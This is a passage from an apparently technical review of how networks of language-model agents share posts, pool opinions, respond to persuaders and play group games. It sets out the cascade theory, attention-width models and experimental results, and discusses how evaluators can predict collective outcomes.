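The first term, s, is the fraction of agents that are seeds, which have already shared the post. The factor 1 − s is the fraction that are not seeds. The weight eₖ is the probability that the agent at the end of a link has k contacts. An agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten times as many links as an agent with one, so eₖ equals kpₖ/k̄, where pₖ is the fraction of agents with k contacts and k̄ is the average number of contacts.

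A(k, q) is the probability that this agent shares because of its other k − 1 contacts. The calculation leaves out the contact at the near end of the link because the question is whether the agent could have shared before that contact did. If each of the other contacts has shared with probability q, then

A(k, q) = Σₘ C(k − 1, m) qᵐ(1 − q)^(k − 1 − m) F(m, k),

where C(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the k − 1 contacts. Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly m of them have shared, multiplied by the effective response to m.

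The final size of the cascade is then

s + (1 − s) Σₖ pₖ H(k, q),

where H(k, q) is calculated like A(k, q) but with all k contacts. The weights change from eₖ to pₖ because the final size counts each agent once, however many links it has.

For example, suppose every agent has three contacts, 10% of agents are seeds, and an agent's probability of sharing in a single decision is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when one, two or three contacts have shared. The effective responses are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.874. An agent at the end of a link has two other contacts, so

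q = 0.1 + 0.9[0.1 × 2q(1 − q) + 0.37q²].

Starting from q = 0, repeated substitution gives 0.1, 0.120 and 0.124, and q settles at about 0.125. The final-size formula gives about 14.1%, so the seeds gain only a few followers.

With a steeper response, the equation for q can have several solutions. The cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the smallest solution. As the share of seeds increases, that solution may disappear, and the predicted size then jumps to the next solution, producing a tipping point.

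Baumann and Starnini calculated the share of seeds at which the predicted cascade first reaches half of the agents:

| Post | Sparse random | Denser random | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | Above 30%, if at all | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

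The theory assumes that the network has few short loops and that an agent's number of contacts is unrelated to the number each of its contacts has. The random networks nearly meet both conditions. On the hub network, well-connected agents link to poorly connected ones slightly more often than expected by chance, but the theory still works well there.

### How much the agreement proves

The predictions closely matched the full simulations on all three networks. As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, this is expected because the prompt contains only the post, m and k, and the model has no memory. A random draw with probability f(m, k) is therefore statistically the same as a query to the model. The match is a check on the measurements and the mean-field theory, but it isn't evidence that agents with richer prompts would be equally predictable.

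The one noticeable discrepancy was that the post about defunding the police and, to a lesser extent, the post about limiting migration spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than predicted from their measured responses. Sampling error in those measurements may have contributed, since small errors have large effects near a tipping point.

The more informative test is to leave out the number of contacts and check whether the prediction still works. If it does, the evaluator needs far fewer measurements.

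### Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts

Baumann and Starnini first gave every agent the same response curve. To get it, they expressed each of the separate curves as a function of the fraction of contacts that had shared, then averaged the curves for all the numbers of contacts that occur in the network.

On the hub network, the average describes most agents poorly. About 71% of agents have three to five contacts. Only 11% have ten or more, but these agents have so many different numbers of contacts that their curves make up 94% of the average. For the post about limiting migration, the average response reaches one half when about 20% of contacts have shared. For agents with three to five contacts, the response reaches one half when between 37% and 46% have shared.

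The average therefore makes most agents seem much too willing to share. It predicts that a post needs at most 1% of agents as seeds to reach half of the hub network, while the full response gives tipping points from 4.4% to 13.3%. For seed shares between the average's tipping point and the full response's, the average's prediction of the post's reach is wrong by almost the whole population.

An average that gives every curve the same weight is easy to beat, so Baumann and Starnini also tried two more sensible averages. One weights each curve by the number of agents with that many contacts. The other weights it by the total number of links those agents have, which reflects how often a cascade reaches them. They also tested the curve for 155 contacts as a stand-in for a response measured in one large group where every agent sees all the others.

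The table gives the average error in the predicted final size, in percentage points of the population. The error is the absolute difference from the full prediction, averaged over 25 seed shares from 0.5% to 30% and then over the four posts.

| Response given to every agent | Sparse random | Denser random | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.9 | 7.1 | 24.9 |
| Average weighted by agents | 6.4 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
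| Average weighted by links | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Large group, read as a fraction | 40.1 | 36.1 | 25.9 |
| Large group, read as a number | 28.6 | 48.1 | 58.7 |

Better weighting removes more than half of the error on the hub network, so much of the plain average's failure there comes from how it was built. But across all 12 combinations of post and network, the error is still at least 2.9 points when weighted by agents and at least 4.2 points when weighted by links. Both weighted averages also do worse than the plain average for the gun post on the denser random network and for the police post on both random networks.

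### A response measured in one large group

The large-group response fails in opposite ways depending on how the evaluator applies it. Suppose an agent has four contacts and one of them has shared. If the evaluator matches the fraction of contacts who have shared, the agent gets the response of a group member who has seen a quarter of 155 others share, or about 39 agents. That is well above the midpoint for an agent with 155 contacts, so the agent usually shares. Applied this way, the response predicts that every post will reach at least half of every network from seeds of only 0.5%.

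If the evaluator instead matches the number of sharers, the agent gets the response of a group member who has seen one of 155 others share. That response is close to zero, so the predicted cascade hardly grows beyond the seeds. On the hub network, it adds at most 1.1 percentage points.

A single average is exact when every agent in a network has the same number of contacts, because there is only one curve to average. A large-group response can fail even on such a network, because the group is the wrong size for the agents it is used to describe. On regular networks with 6 to 12 links per agent, the error was 19 to 65 points when the response was read as a fraction and 16 to 66 points when it was read as a number.

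### Inequality in the number of contacts

The denser random network and the hub network differ slightly in the average number of links per agent, as well as in how unequally links are distributed. To isolate the effect of inequality, Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven links, then moved links step by step towards better-connected agents while keeping the average at seven.

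The measure of inequality was the average number of contacts of the agent at the end of a random link. As it rose from seven to about 10.4, the plain average's error rose from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post. This error tended to grow with inequality in all 16 tests, which covered four posts and four average numbers of links. The same was true in 15 of the tests for the average weighted by links, but in only 11 for the average weighted by agents.

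The effect of the mean number of links is less clear. At the same level of relative inequality, raising it from 6 to 12 increased the plain average's error from 8.2 to 20.5 points but reduced the link-weighted average's error from 5.6 to 2.8 points. An evaluator who tested only the plain average might wrongly conclude that dense networks are harder to predict.

### The gun post on the sparse network

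In most cases, the plain average predicts too much spread. The exception is the gun post on the sparse network, where the average fails to predict a large cascade.

Most agents on this network have few contacts, and they readily repeat this post after one contact has shared it. The theory predicts that the cascade jumps to about 73% of the population when about 1.6% of agents (16) are seeded with the post. That is nearly everyone it could reach, because only about 80% of agents belong to the sparse network's one large connected part. In the full simulations, the post reached half of the agents when about 3% were seeded.

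Watts's condition for large cascades helps explain the jump. A single seed can start a large cascade only if each new sharer can tip, on average, more than one further agent on its own. On the sparse network, this number is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. The gun post's value is close enough to one that a few extra seeds can start a large cascade.

Averaging understates this willingness to share. When one of three contacts has shared the gun post, the measured probability that an agent shares it is 0.82, but the average response at the same fraction is 0.45. The cascade predicted from the average never tips, and at some seed shares it is about 50 percentage points too small. An evaluator who screened posts with this prediction would judge the one post that spreads easily on this network to be fairly harmless.

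On the other two networks, the gun post spreads mostly through agents with more contacts, and these agents respond to it much as they do to the other posts. The average overpredicts the gun post's spread on both networks.

### Why a correction factor does not work

An evaluator can't replace the extra measurements with a correction calculated from the network alone, because the plain average's error also depends on the post. On the same sparse network, the plain average underpredicts the gun post by up to 50 points and overpredicts the post about limiting migration by up to 19.

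Baumann and Starnini derived a formula that explains why. When the two predictions are close, the error in the final size is approximately

Σ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)],

where the sum covers all combinations of m and k. F is the effective response based on the full measurements, and F̄ is the one based on the average. The weight W(m, k) is never negative. It is large for combinations that agents often encounter during the cascade and small for those they rarely do.

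Sharing can therefore depend equally on the number of contacts overall for two posts, but the errors can differ. For example, the average might be wrong by 0.2 for one post when one of three contacts has shared it, and by 0.2 for another when nine of ten have. In a small cascade, many agents have one contact who has shared and hardly any have nine, so only the first error matters much.

In the experiment, for example, three posts on the denser random network have almost the same overall difference between F and F̄, but their errors are 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 percentage points. In a wider test, Baumann and Starnini summarized each post's dependence on the number of contacts in a single value that did not involve the network. Dividing each post's error by this value should have given the same result for every post on a given network, but the results typically differed by a factor of about two.

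The weights also grow near a tipping point. If each additional sharer leads to another 0.9 sharers on average, the total effect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times the original change. A small error in the response can then determine whether a post spreads at all, so evaluators need the most precise measurements near the tipping point.

The formula helps explain errors, but it doesn't reduce the number of measurements needed, because calculating F requires the full response. It also fails when one prediction has tipped and the other has not, as on the hub network.

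### Do measurements from well-mixed groups carry over?

Other researchers have successfully predicted group behaviour from responses measured in well-mixed groups. Flint and colleagues did so for the naming game with randomly chosen partners, and De Marzo and colleagues for groups in which every agent sees all the others.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the second approach to nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They fitted two numbers to each model's responses, one for how strongly it follows the majority and one for its own preference between the two opinions. They used these numbers to predict how many stubborn agents would tip a group of 50 ordinary ones. The observed tipping points clustered around the predictions. In one case, the group kept its new opinion even after the researchers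 removed the stubborn agents.

All of this is consistent with the errors in post sharing. In a group of 50 where everyone sees everyone, each agent observes the other 49, so one response describes every agent. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also stress that an agent reacts to the collective opinion it observes, not to the population's true composition. On a network, the observed opinion can differ from one agent to the next.

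It is harder to tell whether a response measured in a well-mixed group also holds on a network where agents have different numbers of contacts. Passaro and colleagues assume it does when they apply the naming-game policies of Flint and colleagues to networks with hubs. Baumann and Starnini point out this assumption, but their experiment does not show that it is wrong, because the prompt in post sharing includes the agent's number of contacts, while a hub's prompt in the naming game has the same form as any other agent's.

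*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that one response rule can transfer between networks. In the experiments, groups of 32 agents exchanged messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts and repeatedly answered a question with two possible answers. The researchers used random networks to fit a rule for how an agent's next answer depends on its contacts' current answers. They then tested the rule on new random networks and on three types of network not used for fitting.

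For groups based on GPT-4o mini, the rule predicted agents' next answers with an accuracy of 85.0% to 97.8%, on a scale where always repeating the current answer scores 50%. A simpler rule that replaced an agent's contacts with the average opinion of the whole group scored 51.3% to 73.4%. Predicting all eight rounds from the initial answers was harder. The contact-based rule scored 59.7% to 89.3% on this task, and the group-average rule scored 55.5% to 63.2%.

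This is good evidence that an evaluator doesn't always need a new measurement for every network. But the rule that transferred still depends on the number of contacts, because it adds up their answers instead of averaging them. If all contacts are friendly, a majority of 20 to 10 has ten times the effect of a majority of 2 to 1. El and colleagues scored the predictions by individual answers, so their results don't show whether the same rule would correctly locate the tipping point of a cascade among 1,000 agents.

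Baumann and Starnini consider their result consistent with the finding by De Marzo and colleagues that agents generally follow majorities less closely in larger groups, but the similarity is limited. In the earlier experiment, an agent in an evenly split group was equally likely to choose either opinion, whatever the group's size, and larger groups only made it less sensitive to a majority. In post sharing, an agent with more contacts reaches a 50% chance of sharing when a smaller fraction of them have shared.

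Evaluators can't assume that either pattern holds for a new model or task. An easy first check is to ask the model about the same fraction at very different numbers of contacts, such as 2 of 10 and 20 of 100. If the answers differ and the network includes both agents with few contacts and agents with many, using a single response for all of them is likely to be misleading. If the answers match, or if every agent has the same number of contacts and the evaluator measures the response at that number, a single response may be enough.

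### Limits and cost

The results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Baumann and Starnini have not tested whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist with different wording. The prompt also equates sharing with support, so the results don't cover agents that share a post to criticize it. The number of contacts may affect newer models differently. El and colleagues obtained accurate predictions for mixed groups of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they used their own task and fitted rule.

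How a platform displays popularity could also change the result. These agents see both m, the number of their contacts that have shared the post, and k, their total number of contacts. If a platform showed only m, agents with the same m would get identical prompts even if they had different numbers of contacts, so their responses could depend only on m. Agents that saw only a percentage could respond only to the percentage.

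All the networks were synthetic and had few groups of agents who were all linked to each other. In real social networks, two contacts of the same agent are often linked and may have shared a post for the same reason. The theory is less accurate on networks with this kind of clustering, although Baumann and Starnini note that other cascade theories can handle some forms of it.

Measuring every combination of number of contacts and count seen takes many queries. An agent with k contacts can see k different counts above zero, so the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the largest number of contacts. On the two random networks, no agent has more than 18 contacts, and measuring every combination up to that size with 200 queries each would take 34,200 queries per post. Covering the hub network took about two million queries. An evaluator could measure only some combinations and estimate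 the rest, but nobody yet knows whether language models respond regularly enough for this to be safe.

Measuring the response is easier to justify if the evaluator can reuse the measurements. Once they have measured it, they can predict a cascade on another network without further queries, as long as the measurements cover the numbers of contacts that agents have there. Simulating the whole population requires new queries for each network.

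Agents with personas, memories or information about who shared a post would need more measurements. With ten personas, for example, the hub network would take about 20 million queries per post. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one such feature at a time and comparing the predictions with full simulations until the two agree. The gap at each step would indicate how much the missing information matters.

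## Beliefs and game choices when agents see some of their peers

In the post-sharing experiment, each prompt summarized an agent's contacts in two numbers, and the agent could only share the post or decline. Agents that discuss a question, by contrast, read several messages at once, may rely mostly on one of them, and may change their minds without posting anything. A record of which agents received which messages is therefore weak evidence of whose opinions shaped the group's conclusion or how much any agent's view changed.

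### How many opinions a group uses

In weighted-average models of opinion, such as Morris DeGroot's from 1974, the network fixes how much weight an agent gives to each contact. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such models overstate how much information language model agents pool, because an agent with limited context takes in only part of what reaches it. They therefore separate exposure from realized influence. Exposure is everything the network makes available to an agent, even if the agent never uses it. Realized influence is the weight each source gets in the agent's next belief.

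Their model first gives each source a score, which is the reader's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's social power. Social power measures how central a source is, counting indirect as well as direct readers. The weight that reader i gives to source j is

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β),

where sᵢⱼ is the score and β is the attention width. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight. At β = 0.3, they get 81%, 15% and 4%, and at β = 10 they get 35%, 33% and 32%.

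Each agent starts with its own noisy estimate of some true value. After several rounds, the group's average is a weighted sum of those first estimates, with weights qᵢ that add up to one. If the errors in the first estimates are independent and equally large, the group's average is as precise as a simple average of

N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ qᵢ²

estimates. This is the effective sample size. It is 1,000 when 1,000 agents have equal weight, but only about four when one agent has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest. If the first estimates have a standard deviation of 10 units, the group's average has one of about 0.3 units in the first case and 5 in the second.

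All 1,000 agents could end up with the same belief in either case, so an evaluator can't tell from agreement alone whether a consensus is well founded. Divergence from independent judgement, which the song experiment measured, isn't enough either, because agents also have to move away from their first opinions to pool what they know.

### When attention turns into herding

When attention is very wide, each agent gives equal weight to all its sources. If the network is connected and every link runs both ways, an agent's weight in the final consensus is then proportional to its number of links dᵢ, and the effective sample size approaches

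(Σᵢ dᵢ)² / Σᵢ dᵢ².

For 1,000 agents with an average of four links, this is 1,000 if every agent has exactly four. It falls to 800 if the number of links has a standard deviation of two, and to 200 if it is eight, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example for message spread. Wide attention therefore does not fully correct for hubs.

Narrow attention can be far worse. Suppose one agent is the highest-scoring source for every other agent, and that agent listens mainly to one other. Liu and colleagues prove that the effective sample size then cannot exceed eight once attention is narrow enough, however many agents join the group.

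Narrow attention did little harm on its own, though. In a test where agents estimated a number, narrowing attention from β = 10 to β = 0.1 raised the group's error only from 4.9 to 5.5 when social power played no part. When the weights favoured powerful sources, the error was 4 to 6 at β = 10 and about 42 at β = 0.1. Without social power, agents probably concentrated on different sources, so no single source dominated the group.

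### Tests with a wrong agent at the hub

Liu and colleagues also tested groups on reasoning tasks. In HiddenBench, each of 24 agents holds a different clue to a problem, and the group needs to combine the clues. With a confidently wrong agent in the most influential position, going from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, 16 agents try to identify a hidden adversary. With the adversary in the most influential position, the improvement was 61 points. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, but the collapse under narrow attention also occurred with Llama 3.1 8B.

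When the researchers removed the source that was wrong, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse. These tests therefore measure how badly a group does when it concentrates on a source that is wrong, and concentrating on a well-informed source could help.

In the experiments, the software calculates the weights and then shows each agent only the smallest set of peers that together hold 90% of its weight. In the example with three sources, the agent would see all three at β = 1, two at β = 0.3 and one at β = 0.1. The results are good evidence that the choice of messages in a prompt can cause herding, but they do not measure how much of a full prompt an agent would ignore. An evaluator could test this by changing one message at a time and recording how far the answer moves.

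The researchers also checked the averaging model against the agents' numerical estimates. They told agents to keep some weight on their first estimate in only some of these runs, and inferred from each agent's behaviour how much weight it actually kept. The model explained about 74% of the variation in the group's estimates. They also report that the gap between model and agents stayed below a theoretical limit in all 254 comparisons, but this is weak evidence for the model because they calculated the limit from the agents' deviations in the same runs, so the gap could not have exceeded it. The limit does not apply to the HiddenBench and Werewolf runs, which the researchers model as if agents kept no weight on their first opinions. For those tasks, the theory correctly predicts that narrow attention reduces accuracy, but not by how much.

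Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that gives each source a penalty, which rises when the source gets more than an equal share of attention and lowers its weight for every reader. If this balances attention exactly, all the first estimates count equally. With narrow attention and one penalty update per round, accuracy rose from 10% to 61% on HiddenBench but only from 5% to 18% on Werewolf. Updating the penalties until attention was fully balanced in every round would have brought Werewolf to 24%. Equal weighting is best only if agents are about equally reliable.

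Agents' positions in the network can matter even when there is no wrong answer to copy. In a third task, agents had to choose colours different from their neighbours'. The researchers mixed stronger and weaker models and changed only their positions. Putting the stronger agents at the centre instead of the edge reduced the number of conflicts by 1.5 in groups of eight and by 10.6 in groups of 50.

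### Reach, movement and changing sides

A persuasive message can reach every agent without changing any agent's mind, so an evaluator needs to measure reach, the average change in stance, and how many agents change sides. Suppose a message reaches 100 agents on a sparse network and 100 on a dense one, and stances run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On the sparse network, ten agents move from 0.45 to 0.55, which is an average change of 0.01 across all 100. On the dense network, 40 agents move from 0.60 to 0.90, which is an average change of 0.12. The average change is larger on the dense network, but no agents change sides there because the 40 that moved were already in favour. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

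*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks how agents' beliefs change on five networks of 18 to 42 agents. Each network copies the links among the accounts around one Twitter user, but not the users' identities or posts. For ten rounds, the most-followed agent argues for a policy statement, while the other agents read a limited feed and can post, comment, repost or like. In half of the runs, a second persuader argues for the opposite position. The experiment uses 55 statements and four models from OpenAI and Google, and runs each setup twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

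After each round, every agent except the persuaders answers a question with seven options, from strongest opposition to strongest support. The researchers read the probability pₖ that the model gives to each option k and calculate the stance as

b = Σₖ pₖ(k − 1)/6.

An agent that gives equal probability to options 4 and 5 has a stance of about 0.58. Recording only its most likely answer would hide small changes and might make the agent seem to jump from one option to the next.

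With one persuader, 69–83% of agents on the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's position, compared with 22–52% on the densest network. With two persuaders, the order reversed, and 37–55% of agents on the sparser networks moved that far towards the first persuader, compared with 49–68% on the densest.

This does not show that density caused the difference, because only one of the five networks was dense and it may differ from the others in other ways. The software also gave agents closer to the persuader more favourable starting opinions, so changing the network changed those opinions too. Assigning them at random would separate their effect from the network's.

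The study counts an agent as "converted" in favour if it ends in favour after moving at least 0.10 in that direction. With one persuader, 53.4% of GPT-4o agents met this definition, but they may include agents that went from mild to strong support. To count agents that changed sides, an evaluator has to compare starting and final stances.

Final stances can also hide changes along the way. When GPT-4o agents faced two persuaders, 57.8% started near neutral and then moved back and forth. The share that ended against the statement was 25.5%, compared with 4.5% with one persuader. An agent that changes sides twice may finish where it started, but someone who acted on its advice in between would have got a different answer.

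With two persuaders, average final stances were closer to the stance each model gave when asked without a network. The persuaders may have partly cancelled each other out, leaving the model's own preference to shape the result, but the agents' personas, assigned starting stances and feeds were also missing when the models were asked without a network. A better baseline would keep the same personas and an ordinary feed but leave out the persuaders.

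### Which messages go with a change of stance

The software logged who wrote each message, who saw it and how it arrived. The researchers could therefore separate messages that came directly from a persuader from those that another agent on the persuader's side had passed on. They then estimated how an agent's next change in stance varied with the number of messages of each kind. These are the estimates per message with two persuaders, where positive numbers mean movement in favour of the statement:

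| Message | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in favour | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, against | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Passed on, in favour | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Passed on, against | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

An agent saw roughly 50 direct messages from each side over a run. Together, these correspond to a movement of 0.16 to 0.26 in favour of the statement and 0.22 to 0.32 against it, depending on the model. Messages passed on by other agents usually went with much less movement, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro, those against the statement went with as much as direct ones. An evaluator who watched only the persuaders would miss the influence of these relayed messages.

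With a single persuader, all the estimates were between −0.0007 and +0.0007, even though most agents on the sparser networks moved towards the persuader. The number of messages an agent saw in a round therefore barely predicted how far it would move next. One possible reason is that the first few messages caused most of the movement. The average stance of GPT-4o agents rose early and then levelled off, which fits this explanation.

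*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* treats these estimates as associations, not causal effects. Agents that see many messages from a persuader also tend to be close to it in the network, so they tend to have started with a different stance from agents that see few. Randomly hiding some messages from some feeds would give a direct estimate of the messages' effect.

Agents' posts showed little of how their views moved. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal of view and 0.11% a hardening, while 12.4% expressed some softening, so counting announced reversals would make persuasion look almost absent. By the second or third round, 94% of messages used a type of persuasive appeal that a persuader had already used, but counting these messages would measure how far the persuader's style spread.

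### Six games with different amounts of information

Choices in a game are easier to measure than beliefs, and an experimenter can decide who sees them. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had groups of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents play six games for 20 rounds. In every game, each agent's choices affected the whole group, but agents could see only the past choices of linked peers and could not exchange messages. Every agent received an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as whether the group's total had been too high.

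After the first round, the software added between zero and 90 one-way links, the maximum for ten agents. These are the group's total payoffs at the two extremes, with later rounds counting slightly less:

| Game | What each agent decides | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Take a safe reward or try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Number guessing | Pick a number so that the group's sum hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
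| Stag hunt | Join a hunt that needs all ten agents, or take a smaller safe reward | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | How much to pay towards a project that pays nothing until it is funded | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| El Farol | Go to a bar that is unpleasant when crowded, or stay at home | 192 | 125 |

Payoffs rose with the number of links in exploration and number guessing, and fell in the last three games. The stag hunt showed no significant trend. In the public goods game, each token returns half a token to the agent that contributes it and five tokens to the whole group. In these groups, low contributions spread more than generous ones. Seeing more of the population can therefore make the outcome worse even when all the information is accurate.

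### Four networks with the same number of links

To separate the arrangement of links from their number, Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 one-way links each. One had hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, and one was well mixed, with no separate communities. The fourth was a "barbell", which consists of two tightly linked groups with a narrow bridge between them. The arrangement made a clear difference in three games, where these were the average payoffs:

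| Game | Hubs | Equal links | Well mixed | Barbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| El Farol | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

Among the other three games, payoffs differed significantly between the four networks only in exploration, and by less than 2%. An evaluator could have used any of the networks to predict payoffs in these three games.

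Ilami and Heydari describe the barbell as reliably the worst arrangement. It has the lowest average in all three games, but it is clearly worse than the network with equal links only in the public goods game. In the threshold game, the two networks' averages differ by 25 points, while each has a standard error of about 130. With 12 runs per network, that difference could easily be due to chance.

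They suggest that each half of the barbell settles into its own bad habit because it sees too little of the other half. The result fits this explanation, but the four networks also differ in clustering and in how quickly behaviour can spread. In all three games, the average payoff was higher with no links than on any of the four networks, which a comparison restricted to networks with 40 links would not have shown.

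### Comparing observed with unobserved peers

Agents on the same model may change their choices together without influencing one another. Ilami and Heydari tested for influence by using the peers that an agent could not see as a comparison group. For each agent i and round t, they fitted

Δaᵢ(t) = α + b_obs × A_obs(t − 1) + b_non × A_non(t − 1) + b_own × aᵢ(t − 1) + error.

Here Δaᵢ(t) is the change in the agent's choice since the previous round. A_obs is the average previous choice of the peers it observed, A_non is the same average for the peers it did not observe, and aᵢ(t − 1) is its own previous choice. Including the agent's own previous choice accounts for the tendency of unusually high or low choices to move back towards the average.

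If something such as a habit of the model moves the whole population, the choices of observed and unobserved peers should both predict the agent's next move. If agents respond to the peers they see, observed peers should predict it better. In number guessing, b_obs was 0.49 and b_non was 0.14, so when observed peers had guessed ten higher on average, the agent's next guess was about 4.9 higher than it otherwise would have been, compared with 1.4 for unobserved peers. In the stag hunt, b_obs was 0.66 and b_non was −0.04.

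The test uses 156 runs per game, and the standard errors allow for agents in the same run influencing one another. It excludes runs with no links or all 90 possible links, because it needs both linked and unlinked peers. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between linked agents, because the experimenters chose the links and agents could not pick peers like themselves.

### An announcement that reaches everyone

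The El Farol game shows how the comparison can go wrong. An agent that goes to the bar earns ten points if fewer than seven of the ten agents go, and loses two points otherwise. An agent that stays home earns one point. After each round, all agents learn the attendance, whatever links they have.

If agents ignored their links and stayed at home after a crowded night, they would still appear in the regression to avoid doing what their observed peers did, because most agents, and so often those peers, had been at the bar that night. The regression would show the same pattern for unobserved peers.

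In the experiment, b_obs was −0.10 and b_non was −0.46. Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that b_non partly reflects the announcement. They read the negative b_obs as evidence that agents also avoid copying the peers they observe, and count the difference of about +0.35 as support for an effect of the links. But the difference is positive because agents responded less strongly to peers they observed than to those they didn't. If the announcement lowers both values by a similar amount, seeing a particular peer at the bar may have made agents more willing to go.

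An evaluator could settle this by comparing agents within the same round. These agents all received the same announcement but saw different peers, so the announcement could not explain a difference between them. The evaluator could also withhold the announcement in some runs.

The network can still matter when everyone receives the same signal. All El Farol groups got the attendance figures, but average payoffs ranged from 110 to 163 depending on how the agents were linked. It would have been wrong to treat the agents as fully informed, because they knew the attendance but not every peer's choice.

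### Predicting groups on new networks

El and colleagues fitted a rule to agents' answers on some types of network, and it also predicted answers on other types. This is the strongest evidence against testing every network separately. They studied over 10,000 groups, using competition mathematics questions and statements about politics. Each agent first answered alone, and the rule predicted the next eight rounds without using any later answers.

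The model borrows from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of materials from interactions between their particles. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours, but heat adds randomness. For agents with two possible answers, A and B, the fitted rule amounts to

P(A) = 1 / [1 + e^(−h)], where h = aF + bU + g.

F is the number of friendly contacts that currently answer A minus the number that answer B. U is the same difference for unfriendly contacts, whom the prompt describes as sources the agent tends to disagree with. The agent's own leaning is g, which the researchers estimate from its persona and the question. For example, suppose a = 0.5 and an agent has no unfriendly contacts. If its friendly contacts favour A by two, the agent answers A with probability 73% when it has no leaning of its own (g = 0) and 50% when g = −1.

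The estimated weight on friendly contacts was higher than the weight on unfriendly ones for every combination of model and question type. The unfriendly weight was still positive in six of the eight combinations, so agents usually moved towards the answers of sources they supposedly disagreed with. This helps explain why groups tended towards consensus instead of splitting into stable camps. Influence was also strong enough, relative to the randomness in agents' answers, to stop groups from remaining undecided.

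El and colleagues sorted groups by whether they kept, lost, gained or switched a majority. The model's predictions for the share of groups in each category were off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. Predicting the outcome for a particular group was harder because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended in different categories. An evaluator should therefore judge such a model on how well it predicts the distribution of outcomes rather than the result of one run.

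An evaluator who applies the fitted rule to a new network still needs to know which agents are linked, because F and U depend on each agent's contacts. For GPT-4o mini and political statements, the rule correctly predicted 76.7% of answers over the eight rounds on new random networks. A version that used the group's average opinion in place of each agent's contacts correctly predicted 60.4%.

Knowing the network did not always improve predictions, however. On mathematics questions, the group-average version predicted 84.2% of answers from Gemma 3n agents, compared with 81.5% for the version that used the network. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 68.6% and 65.4%. El and colleagues prefer a measure that gives more weight to rare changes of mind. On that measure, the two versions were level for Gemma, and the network version was about three points ahead for Qwen. Once agents in these groups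 became confident, they were often close to unanimous, so an agent's contacts differed little from the whole group.

In one example, a group kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network but switched to the opposite answer in all four runs on a square grid. The researchers say such cases are uncommon. The random network also mixed friendly and unfriendly links, while the grid had only friendly ones, so the networks differed in more than the arrangement of their links.

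The researchers tested four types of network, but no hub networks, so a rule fitted on their results might fail for an agent with far more contacts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* found that, for post sharing, agents' responses can change with the number of contacts. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers selected questions on which the models' answers varied. An evaluator with a similar task could fit the rule on a few small networks, then run the agents on one network that resembles the intended network. Further runs would be most useful where the prediction fails or where a small change in the starting opinions would reverse the prediction.

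### The same outcome through different rules

A model can also match a group's outcome without matching how its members decide. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat an experiment in which about 600 people on a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Of nine language models, they chose the one whose overall cooperation rate came closest to the human rate, so some of the agreement reflects this selection. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and reached similar levels on a grid and on a network with unequal numbers of links. On the grid, though, individual cooperation rates varied less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 0.069 and 0.170. After an agent on the grid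 had defected, the link between its neighbours' cooperation and its next choice was also the reverse of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data but did not remove the difference in decision rules. The similar overall cooperation rates therefore give little reason to expect that agents and people would react alike if the payoffs or the network changed.

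## Errors and plans spreading through teams of working agents

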